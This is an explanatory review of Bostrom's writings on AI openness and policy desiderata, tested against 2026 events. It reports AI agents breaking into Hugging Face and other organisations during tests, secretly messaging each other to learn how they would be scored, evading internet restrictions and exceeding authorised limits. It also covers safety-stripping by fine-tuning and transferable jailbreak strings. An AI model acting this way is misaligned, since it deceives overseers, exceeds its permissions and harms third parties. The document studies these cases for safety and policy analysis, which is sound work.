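Bostrom used digital minds, as well as cheap biological weapons, to illustrate the dangers of a world without global coordination. If independent owners can copy digital workers freely, each owner has a reason to keep making copies until one more worker, working as hard as possible, earns only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. If those workers can suffer, the result could be a huge population with miserable lives. A country that protected them might lose the business to another, since software moves easily across borders. The desiderata paper responds to the same kind of worry by proposing conditional stabilization, which would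 impose tight global coordination only if it proved necessary.

Bostrom concluded that the political effects of a closer race seem to increase existential risk, but he was less sure that they are bad for people alive today. A future civilisation might have so many resources that even a tiny share would give a person almost everything they could want. Most people would then gain far more by going from no share to a small one than from a small one to a large one. He acknowledged in a note that a close race might be worth some extra danger to people alive today if it spread the benefits widely.

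### Why many AIs might not check one another

A supporter of openness could accept that it leads to many AIs and argue that this makes the world safer, because the others could contain any system that escaped control. Bostrom found this argument "quite problematic" even apart from his general worries about a multipolar world.

Competition among several AIs would not necessarily benefit humans. Bostrom compared the AIs to early modern humans, whose constant competition with each other did little to help other human species. The AIs might also share a defect. If ten systems each had a 10% chance of a control failure, the chance that all ten would fail would be one in ten billion if the failures were independent, but 10% if the systems were copies with the same flaw. Openness makes shared defects more likely because different laboratories can build on the same code.

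The systems might also interact unexpectedly. Simple trading programs contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within minutes, and more capable systems might find new ways to cause trouble or to cooperate. Even a stable balance could end if one AI made a breakthrough that put it far ahead. If a balance between AIs did help, Bostrom thought a single developer might be better placed to create it, because that developer could give the AIs equal abilities. But those AIs would probably be more alike, and so more likely to fail together.

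Bostrom wrote that openness would help only if different goals were enough to make AIs check each other, even if they had the same design. Separate developers would naturally give their systems different goals, while a single developer would have little reason to build an AI that worked against the developer's own interests. The AIs might then compete to serve people, as companies compete for customers. But companies operate under laws that a state enforces. For a world with no state strong enough to control the AIs, he suggested a comparison with 17th-century Europe, where small principalities had to hope that a powerful ally would protect them.

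An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Because these agents came from one developer, the incident shows that similar systems can cooperate to cause harm, but not that rival developers' systems would.

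Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, while defenders such as hospitals cannot adapt that fast. The defence is still an example of one developer's AI helping to stop another's, and it was possible partly because the model was open.

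### Closed races and concentrated power

Closed laboratories also race each other for customers, investors and staff, and a rival can reach the same idea independently, so secrecy may not create the lead that Bostrom's argument depends on. If a safety method takes six months, increasing a company's lead from five months to seven makes the method possible, but increasing it from one week to seven weeks does not. Secrecy is easier to defend if safety work comes in smaller pieces, so that each extra week of lead allows more of it, as in the race model.

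Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from studying the system properly, whether or not it produces a useful lead. Bostrom argued that openness makes a race closer than it would otherwise be. He did not claim that secrecy makes a race slow.

A more serious reply is that secrecy concentrates power. A lead long enough for a six-month pause might also be long enough for the leader to use its system against everyone else. Openness gives some protection against a reckless or power-hungry leader, but it also takes away a careful leader's chance to slow down. The choice between openness and secrecy depends heavily on what the leader is like, which outsiders can hardly judge if the leader is secretive.

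Even a careful leader might not use its lead for safety. In the race model, the best team takes as many precautions as its lead allows because it understands the risk and would also suffer from a disaster. A company that underestimated the danger might instead use its lead to build a more capable product. This weakens the case for secrecy unless the developer has also made a verifiable commitment to slow down.

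### Leads and pauses in 2026

Epoch AI has some evidence on how long real leads last. It compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the earlier record of leading models. The open models were four months behind on average when Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if the older model was not significantly better. The average lag was six months when the open model had to have the higher estimated score. In April, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

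The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI noted that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks and that closed companies do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch AI's average, the lag would be nearly eight months.

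Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are also somewhat longer than four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American systems. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

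Leads among the top models have become shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the organization's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

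A developer that paused for Bostrom's six months of control work on the day its model took the lead would typically lose first place after seven weeks, with about 19 weeks of work left. On Epoch AI's main estimate, an open model would match the paused system after four months, two months before the work was done. Only GPT-4's lead would clearly have been long enough to finish the work.

These comparisons are rough. The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a company that replaces its own leading model has not lost its lead. A company may also have a better system it has not released. If the leading company stopped, its competitors might slow down too, because some of them learn from the leaders' models. A slightly higher benchmark score is also very different from being first to superintelligence.

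The gaps between leading developers are also weak evidence about openness. Most of these developers are closed, yet their models rarely stay ahead for long, which shows that secrecy is not enough to secure a long lead. Openness could still make a difference, since the gaps might be even smaller if these companies published everything, and nobody can observe the same race under both policies.

A group of companies might be able to pause for longer than any one of them could alone without losing the lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If every American developer paused for six months, the average gap would be barely longer than the pause, and the smallest would be shorter. The pause would therefore require agreement among the American companies, and perhaps with the Chinese ones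 too.

In February 2026, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new safety policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is very close to the behaviour Bostrom expected in a tight race. It is evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, but not that openness was responsible, because Anthropic's closest rivals were mostly closed.

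Six months later, companies did pause some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. Until 28 August, it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these measures. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

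OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, which it defined broadly. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Accounts from late September gave no end date for the pause, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

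These decisions count against the strongest version of Bostrom's claim, that a leader in a close race cannot pause at all. OpenAI stopped work that mattered to its business while it had strong competitors. But the August pause lasted two weeks, compared with six months in his example, and both companies kept other work going. They were also responding to incidents that had already drawn public attention. A developer on the verge of superintelligence might have to stop for much longer because of a danger that had not yet materialized, with far more to lose if a rival carried on.

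## The openness paper on what to share and when

A developer that wants to protect its lead can still share some of what it knows, for example by publishing its safety research while keeping its training code private. Bostrom ended the openness paper by going through the kinds of information a developer might share and judging each one separately.

### Verdicts by type

| Type of information | Verdict | Reason | Condition |
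|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Depends on the date | Sharing brings near-term benefits but makes the final race closer | Early sharing costs less if the information would have spread anyway by the final stage |
| Data | Similar to code | A data set often matters for one application and little for research | Developers may need to protect users' privacy |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good | Sharing helps every developer and lets outsiders contribute | It must not reveal too much else |
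| Capabilities and expectations | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify | The effect may depend on who receives the information |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Openness favours projects with widely attractive goals and builds trust | Rivals cooperate more if they expect to gain from each other's success |

The paper's firmest verdict is on safety methods, but it can be hard to share them without also advancing capabilities. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its model behaves well only when it can tell that it is being tested. Publishing this would help other laboratories design better tests without teaching them to build a stronger model. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Bostrom did not say how much of this spillover would be too much.

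Openness about capabilities would help society prepare, and it would also show a government when and where to step in if it wanted to take over a leading project, so Bostrom expected it to make nationalisation more likely. He expected openness about code to make nationalisation less likely, because it spreads the technology across many groups and countries and leaves less for any one government to seize. He was unsure whether nationalisation would be good or bad, since that depends on who would control the technology otherwise.

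A developer might also tell only selected audiences what its systems can do. Bostrom described two views on this without choosing between them. Technocrats might fear a repeat of Europe's debate over genetically modified crops, in which they think public involvement held back a useful technology. Supporters of direct democracy might reply that programmers, executives and officials have narrow interests and should not decide such matters alone.

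Openness about goals has a weakness that he did not discuss. A company can easily announce admirable goals it does not hold, so rivals learn more from things they can check, such as who can dismiss the chief executive or who receives the profits.

### Starting open and closing later

Bostrom's main argument against sharing code and science concerns the last stage of the race, when a developer with only a small lead could be unable to pause. If that stage is far off, information published today would probably have reached everyone by then anyway. For example, a training method might take a year to spread without publication. If a developer publishes it five years before the final stage, its rivals would still have had the method four years before that stage without publication. If the developer publishes it six months before the final stage, rivals get a method that would otherwise have reached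 them too late.

A project might therefore start open, collect the near-term benefits and close at the right time. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had suggested much the same course in an email that January.

The plan requires a developer to recognise in advance when to stop sharing. Open models in 2026 are months behind closed ones, which suggests that new methods spread quickly and that a developer could stay open until perhaps a year before the final stage. But nobody can reliably tell when the final stage is a year away. Publishing code early can also help new competitors hire staff, attract investors and gain experience, and they keep these advantages after the code is outdated and the publisher has stopped sharing.

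One of the main reasons to favour openness is the hope that no single group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom concluded that reversible openness is not "a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI", because a project could close whenever it liked.

A promise to share would make the race safer by reducing enmity, but only if rivals believe it. In one case of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving the enmity between five teams cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. Rivals have little reason to believe a developer that keeps the option to stop sharing, but a developer that gives up that option cannot protect its lead when a pause might matter most.

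Bostrom thought that openness might bind a developer somewhat, through a professional norm or a commitment that is hard to abandon. That would build goodwill, but it would also tend to keep the developer open during the period when he considered openness most dangerous.

In a note, Bostrom added a reason to start closed. If it is easier to go from closed to open than from open to closed, a project that starts closed keeps a valuable option, because it can still open later. He kept the note in the journal version, Bostrom (2017), but didn't say why one direction might be easier. An obvious reason is that nobody can withdraw information once others have copied it. The note is one sentence long, but later research on open models relies heavily on the same idea.

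### Other ways to align rivals

Since the promise of openness is weak, Bostrom suggested more direct ways to give developers an interest in each other's success. These included joint research ventures, pledges of collaboration, shared principles that advanced AI should serve the common good, and cross-holdings, in which companies own shares in each other.

Suppose the owners of two equal companies swap 30% of their shares. If one company ends up worth $100 billion and the other nothing, the winner's original owners have $70 billion and the loser's have $30 billion. The swap cuts the gap between winning and losing from $100 billion to $40 billion, so both sides have less reason to take risks to win. A neutral third party could also monitor companies' progress, help them coordinate at important moments and settle disputes.

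Cross-holdings are harder to reverse than a publication policy, because the other side owns the shares. But they work only as long as the winner respects property rights. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore its shareholders, so cross-holdings are most useful before anyone has that much power. They also don't help people who own no shares.

### Krakovna's response and the missing weights

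Krakovna wrote the main early response in August 2016. She thought complete openness and complete secrecy would both be very bad, and argued for deciding separately how open to be about each part of the work. She agreed with Bostrom that openness about strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, is probably beneficial, and concentrated on technical information, which he had mostly treated as a single category.

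Krakovna considered papers and data more essential to research than code, and less dangerous to share. It is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper, partly because neural networks have many settings that take skill to tune. But if someone released all the code for an artificial general intelligence, anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it might copy itself across the internet. Still, she did not favour keeping all code secret, because researchers want recognition and others need to replicate their results.

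She suggested publishing the code for a system's objective but not the code that optimises it, so the public could see what the system was designed to achieve without learning how to build it. This is less helpful for current models, because what a model learns can differ from the objective its developers wrote down. She also proposed that the leading companies agree on guidelines about what to share, although she acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify.

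Neither Krakovna nor Bostrom singled out a trained model's weights, which later became the central subject of the dispute. Someone who has only the code still has to pay to train the model. The weights are the result of training, so anyone who downloads them avoids that cost. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of the time.

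Bostrom expected computing power to remain a major difference between developers who share their algorithms. Publishing a model's weights narrows that gap further, because it gives others part of what the developer's computing power produced. But it also reveals less, because weights published without the training code and data do not show how to make the next model. Bostrom's verdict on code therefore does not automatically apply to weights, since releasing them could bring many more users close to the frontier while leaving the developer's research lead largely intact.

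### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Bostrom mostly considered how openness affects a race between developers. Later researchers paid more attention to deliberate misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), who were both at the Oxford governance programme, considered whether publishing AI research helps people who want to cause harm more than those who want to prevent it.

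In their framework, publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and could not have obtained it otherwise. It therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Publication helps defenders under the same two conditions, but they also need a solution that works, enough people to develop it and an affordable way to put it in place.

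Computer security often meets these conditions. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. The AI researchers who defended open publication borrowed much of their reasoning from this field, but Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison misleading. In one case they described, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals relied on the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Automatic detection might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to avoid it.

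They concluded tentatively that publication would increase the harm from misuse in a significant fraction of cases. The argument is theoretical, with examples, and excludes most of the benefits of open science, so it cannot show that researchers should publish less overall. Its most useful point for the later debate is that different disclosures help different people. A new insight helps skilled teams that had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled teams, and model weights help those who cannot afford the training.

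Three years later the programme's independent successor, GovAI, led a larger study of the same problem. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) counted a model as open if at least its architecture and weights were public. They thought open software had done far more good than harm, but expected that some models would soon be too dangerous to open, at least at first.

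One reason was that users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. For example, a user could disable the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Users can also restore abilities that the developer had suppressed by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Open models can also expose weaknesses in closed ones. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

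If a serious problem appears after release, the developer cannot recall the model or make users install a fix. Seger and colleagues therefore recommended that developers consider releasing the most capable models in stages or giving researchers and auditors controlled access. Some models might become safe to open later, once society had better defences.

This reverses the order in Bostrom's timing argument, where a project starts open and closes later. The two approaches can be combined because Bostrom was describing a project over many years, while Seger and colleagues were describing a single model. A developer could keep each new model closed for some months before opening it, and lengthen the wait as its models became more powerful.

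### The argument about marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the extra risk they create compared with closed models and existing technology. Many warnings about open models do not show how large this extra risk is. For example, an open model may provide information about how a dangerous virus spreads, but the same information is available in a library.

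They proposed six steps for assessing the additional risk from open models. A researcher should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of additional risk, consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and state the remaining assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. An incomplete study can still have the right conclusion, as they acknowledged, but it does not establish that open models make society less safe.

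In their own two assessments, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They found a considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. Open image models had already caused documented harm, non-experts could use them easily, and some ran on an ordinary phone or laptop.

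The result on software flaws dates from February 2024 and no longer holds as it stands. Kapoor and colleagues then knew of no case where criminals had successfully used open models to find such flaws. By 2026, AI agents had broken into a real company, and the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Kapoor and colleagues had said that the risk would change as models and defences improved, so their method holds up better than this result.

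The choice of baseline is a more lasting problem, because each developer can say its model adds little to what others have already released. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%, although no single release looks important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of this kind of accumulation. Shevlane and Dafoe had excluded the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and suggested that researchers choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

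OpenAI's 2025 test of its open model gpt-oss-120b shows how much the added risk of a release depends on the baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had similar scores, so gpt-oss-120b added little risk of this kind. If no such open models had existed, its release would have given everyone nearly the same biological knowledge as the best closed system, without that system's controls.

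Marginal risk is the right measure for a single developer's decision, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already public. It is a poor guide for a government or a group of developers that can affect many releases at once, because they need to consider the total risk.

### What the evidence shows by 2026

Much now depends on whether a developer can build safeguards that keep working after it releases the weights. The results so far are mostly discouraging. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reviewed research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo a model's safety training. An attacker can make the model write these examples instead of collecting them. Another approach, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Researchers defeated leading unlearning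 methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, since fine-tuning cannot bring back what a model never learned. Models trained this way resisted tampering much better and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information through a search tool, and researchers do not yet know which material produces which abilities. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also described filtering as the more robust approach but called the available techniques immature overall.

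These results imply that testing a model with its safeguards in place is not enough before release. Tse and colleagues recommended that developers attack their own models with the methods available to a well-funded opponent, and accept a lower level of dangerous capability in an open model than in a closed one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also calls for tampering tests, and for staged deployment before a full release.

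Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, makes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in rules that permit open release. It also has practical experience of releasing a model in stages. Citing the danger of misuse, it first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. This is close to what Seger and colleagues had recommended three years earlier. The release shows that a developer can delay openness without giving up on it, but it doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm.

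None of this research tests Bostrom's main objection to openness, which is that it could make the final race more dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe concentrated on misuse, Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios, and Tse and colleagues left out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. The evidence on misuse doesn't settle Bostrom's objection, because better safeguards against criminals would not help a developer that has lost the time it needs to make its system safe.

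### Meta's changes of course

In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, but someone leaked them about a week later. Meta then published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 and became a prominent advocate of open models. It kept some legal control through the Llama 2 licence, which barred commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users and barred anyone from training other language models on Llama 2's output.

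In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, and did not publish the new model's weights. Four months later it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. The Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was also urging the United States to lower its barriers to open models.

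Meta could change its policy for new models twice within a few months, but it could not take back the Llama weights that people had already downloaded. Bostrom's objection applies to the policy, because years of open releases did not oblige Meta to open its next model. A rival would have been unwise to treat those releases as a promise to share more advanced AI. The old weights remain available, but they lose value as newer models overtake them.

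Meta's changes only partly test the timing argument. Meta may have closed for reasons other than a belief that superintelligence was near, and commercial reasons could explain both changes. Its return to open weights in August fits Bostrom's point that it is easier to become more open than less open. But Meta could close again, so its return does not make a promise to share more credible.

### Reports on the Hugging Face break-in

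Openness about safety had an unusually public test in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident.

METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test would be scored, and less at stealing the answers. Other developers can use findings like these, without OpenAI's weights or training code, to check whether their own agents have hidden ways to communicate or reasons to attack the systems that grade them.

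The case also fits fairly well with the conditions that Shevlane and Dafoe set out for useful disclosure. Only a few companies run tests like this with such capable agents, and each can repair its own test environment without waiting for millions of users to change their habits. A detailed account of the break-in could still help an attacker, and it also reveals what OpenAI's agents can do. Information about safety failures is therefore partly information about capabilities, and Bostrom's verdict on sharing that kind of information was mixed.

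The reports are weaker evidence that developers will be open when they have a choice. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole matter secret. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The public learned of the earliest cases about three months after they happened. When a failure stays inside a laboratory, there is no outside victim to report it, so Bostrom's recommendation depends on the developer's willingness to publish something that may embarrass it.

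## The policy desiderata paper: method, efficiency and process

Bostrom judged a single policy in the openness paper. With Dafoe and Flynn, he asked more broadly what any good policy should achieve if superintelligence is on the way. They counted the plans of companies, funders and research centres as policies too, so their answers apply to OpenAI as well as to governments.

### The vector field

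Bostrom and colleagues wanted conclusions that people with very different politics could use. So they considered how superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities are today, rather than defending or assuming one standard of what is good.

Let X be the emphasis that someone thinks states should give to an aim, such as economic equality, in today's world. Let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. In those circumstances, the same person should give the aim an emphasis of

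f_Y(X)

where f is a fairly simple rule that works for many different starting points.

Suppose X runs from 0 to 10, and a libertarian gives equality a 1 while a social democrat gives it a 7. AI then takes over most work, so more of the world's income goes to the owners of capital and less to wage earners. Income from capital has always been distributed less equally than income from wages, so inequality grows. If f adds 2, the libertarian moves to 3 and the social democrat to 9. They are still six points apart and would probably still vote for different parties, but both have moved in the same direction. A map of opinions with an arrow at each starting point, which mathematicians call a vector field, would show these changes.

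The rule could take other forms. If f multiplied X by 1.3, the social democrat would move to 9.1 and the libertarian only to 1.3, and someone who gave equality no weight would not move. The circumstances could also change what people mean by equality. In a very rich society, differences in income might matter less and differences in political power more.

The method fails if f has no pattern. The same circumstances might give the libertarian a reason to care more about equality, the social democrat a reason to care less and a religious conservative no reason to change, with no simple rule connecting the three. In that case f would be "nothing more than a lookup table", with a separate entry for each ideology. Analysts would have to go back to defending one standard or examining many separately. Bostrom and colleagues argued that at least some patterns exist. Their claim is easiest to accept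 for human extinction, which would defeat almost every political aim.

It is harder to accept for aims that depend on what people value in daily life. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong, took the method to mean little more than that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that facts may matter to people in almost unrelated ways if one person thinks mainly about material consumption and another about dignity and relationships. For example, if AI made goods nearly free but left most people without work, the first person might worry less about inequality and the second more, so the arrows would point in opposite directions.

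Bostrom and colleagues also required their advice to be universalizable, meaning that it must still be desirable when everyone follows it. Suppose advanced AI gave each of two countries a stronger reason than usual to attack the other. The corresponding advice, to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", would fail this test because neither country would want both to follow it.

Another limitation is that the method shows which way policy should change, but not reliably by how much. A government with 100 officials to assign may learn that twelve aims deserve more of them than usual, but it will not learn how to divide the officials among those aims, which is the harder decision when the aims conflict.

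### The twelve desiderata and the two versions

In the 2018 version, Bostrom and colleagues derived each desideratum from one or more special circumstances and arranged them in four groups.

| Group | Desideratum | Special circumstance | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Huge technological opportunity | Reach safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon |
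| Efficiency | AI safety | AI could cause extreme destruction | Develop affordable control methods and encourage their use |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | Global coordination could fail catastrophically | Take drastic measures in time if nothing else would prevent catastrophe |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Change is very fast and very large | Limit the losses from chaos and conflict |
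| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone bears the risk | Give everyone exposed to the risk a share of the benefits |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Wealth becomes enormous | Satisfy many values that cost only a tiny share of resources |
| Allocation | Continuity | Wealth and power may change hands or concentrate | Keep enough order for people to plan and trade, and avoid needless concentration |
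| Population | Mind crime prevention | Digital minds may be able to suffer | Avoid or minimise their mistreatment |
| Population | Population policy | Digital minds can multiply very quickly | Coordinate decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decisions are unfamiliar, deep and technical | Put people or institutions with these qualities in charge |
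| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Events move very fast | Decide quickly, or be able to slow development |
| Process | Adaptability | AI may undermine existing principles | Let rules and norms change to fit |

Some of this came after the first version, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) dates to December 2016. The LessWrong reader compared the two versions, though not section by section. In 2016 the authors only hinted at the vector field. The last group was called "Mode" and had a single desideratum, "Responsibility and wisdom", which they later replaced with the three in the table. They also rewrote much of the opening.

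It is therefore safest to date the exact wording of the desiderata to 2018, especially in the process group. This affects any comparison with OpenAI's Charter, because a general concern with responsibility and wisdom predates the Charter, but the call for an ability to slow AI development may not.

In the 2018 version, the authors thanked Jack Clark and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI by then, for comments and discussion. The acknowledgement does not show what they said about the work, or whether ideas travelled from Oxford to OpenAI or the other way.

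### Progress, safety and turbulence

The efficiency group concerns the total benefit available, leaving aside how it is divided. In economics, an outcome is inefficient if another possible outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. People of all political views have a reason to avoid inefficiency, and Bostrom and colleagues thought superintelligence would make some kinds of it far more harmful than they are now.

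The paper calls for expeditious progress because the opportunity is so large. A superintelligence could bring technology close to the limits of what is physically feasible. People could then settle other star systems with self-replicating spacecraft, or greatly improve health, lifespan and the quality of experience at home. Expeditious progress here means both that civilisation eventually reaches its full potential and that it advances soon enough for people alive now to enjoy some of the benefits.

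As in the openness paper, a delay matters far more for the second aim than for the first, and the authors left each actor to weigh the two according to its own values. In a footnote, they noted that someone who cares very little about distant extra years of life might want superintelligence to arrive only when they are about to die, because its arrival could briefly raise everyone's risk of death.

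AI safety deserves more emphasis than usual because the risk of extreme outcomes, including human extinction, is plausibly not very small. Bostrom and colleagues proposed judging a policy partly by how much good safety work people would do under it. They wanted methods that make a superintelligence behave as intended "without excessive cost, delay, or performance penalty". Bostrom had described the same obstacles in the openness paper.

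The desideratum also covers the conditions in which developers work. A good control method does not help if a company in a close race decides not to use it for fear of falling behind. A policy that funded excellent research could therefore still fail on safety, for example by rewarding whichever company launched first.

Non-turbulence is a response to the speed and scale of the change. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that governments could rush through bad regulation, or pass good regulation that technology soon overtakes. They expected the problems to be worse between countries, where institutions are weaker and new norms typically take years or decades to establish. If a treaty on military AI took eight years to negotiate, for example, the systems it covers could be obsolete before it was signed.

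Fast progress makes turbulence worse, so the paper's policy aims partly conflict, and the paper does not rank them. A government could reduce turbulence by slowing AI down, but that would also delay the medical benefits. People who mostly want to protect existing patients could therefore cite the paper for the opposite policy from people who mostly want to protect existing institutions.

### Conditional stabilization

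The most contentious desideratum is based on the possibility that the world will need to cooperate but fail to do so. Bostrom and colleagues were thinking of dangers also found in the openness paper, namely a doomsday weapon that is cheap to build, a race in which developers abandon precautions, and countries that weaken protections for digital workers to attract business. In each case, everyone could foresee the disaster and still have a reason to continue.

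They wrote that if such a failure would be catastrophic without "drastic stabilizing measures", someone should take those measures in time. This might require that at least one actor has a feasible way to do one of the following:

- establish a singleton able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory;
- introduce intensive global surveillance, so that authorities could detect an attempt to use the dangerous technology and intercept it;
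- strictly suppress the spread of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge.

They suggested milder preparations. Researchers and philanthropists could study global governance, including the possibility of world government. Governments could work harder on existing international problems, partly for practice, and international bodies could discuss hypothetical emergencies before a real one occurred.

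The policy desiderata paper also considers a much more radical preparation: preferring paths of AI development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. That actor could then stabilize the world if necessary. This idea fits Bostrom's worry in the openness paper that openness makes a singleton less likely, but it conflicts with OpenAI's original hope of preventing any one group from having such power.

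The authors wrote that there "might" need to be an option to establish a singleton or use global surveillance, and the desideratum justifies such measures only if catastrophe would otherwise follow. If ordinary treaties or better defences could prevent the disaster, it gives no reason to go further. An obvious objection is that the desideratum licenses the kind of concentrated power that people should fear from AI, but the authors' wording is more careful than this objection suggests.

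But the condition limits the use of the power more than its creation. Nobody can build a worldwide monitoring system in the week after a cheap doomsday weapon appears. If the option has to be ready in time, some actor must hold much of the equipment, information and authority beforehand, even if the emergency never comes.

Whether it is worth having a means of stabilization ready depends on probabilities that the paper does not estimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a doomsday weapon destroys civilisation, and that having it ready would prevent this four times out of five. That lowers the risk to 1%. If the means of stabilization also creates a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe, the total risk is about 3%, still lower than before. If it creates a 5% chance, the total risk rises to about 6%.

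Someone also has to decide when the condition is met. The actor best able to stabilize the world would have the most information, but it would also gain the most power from declaring an emergency. The desideratum does not specify who should make that judgement or who could overrule it. The universalizability test does not help much here. It rules out "make sure that you are the one who can stabilize the world", since everyone following that would produce a race, but it allows "make sure that someone can", and a country or company that believed the second statement might easily act on the first.

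The objection is stronger under the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which treats merely having unchecked power as a harm. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applied this theory to a superintelligent AI with limited political authority. On Pettit's view, people are dominated if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does, so a perfectly kind ruler whom nobody can challenge still dominates. By the same reasoning, a conditional power to stabilize the world would be domination from the day somebody acquired it, unless other people had effective control over it.

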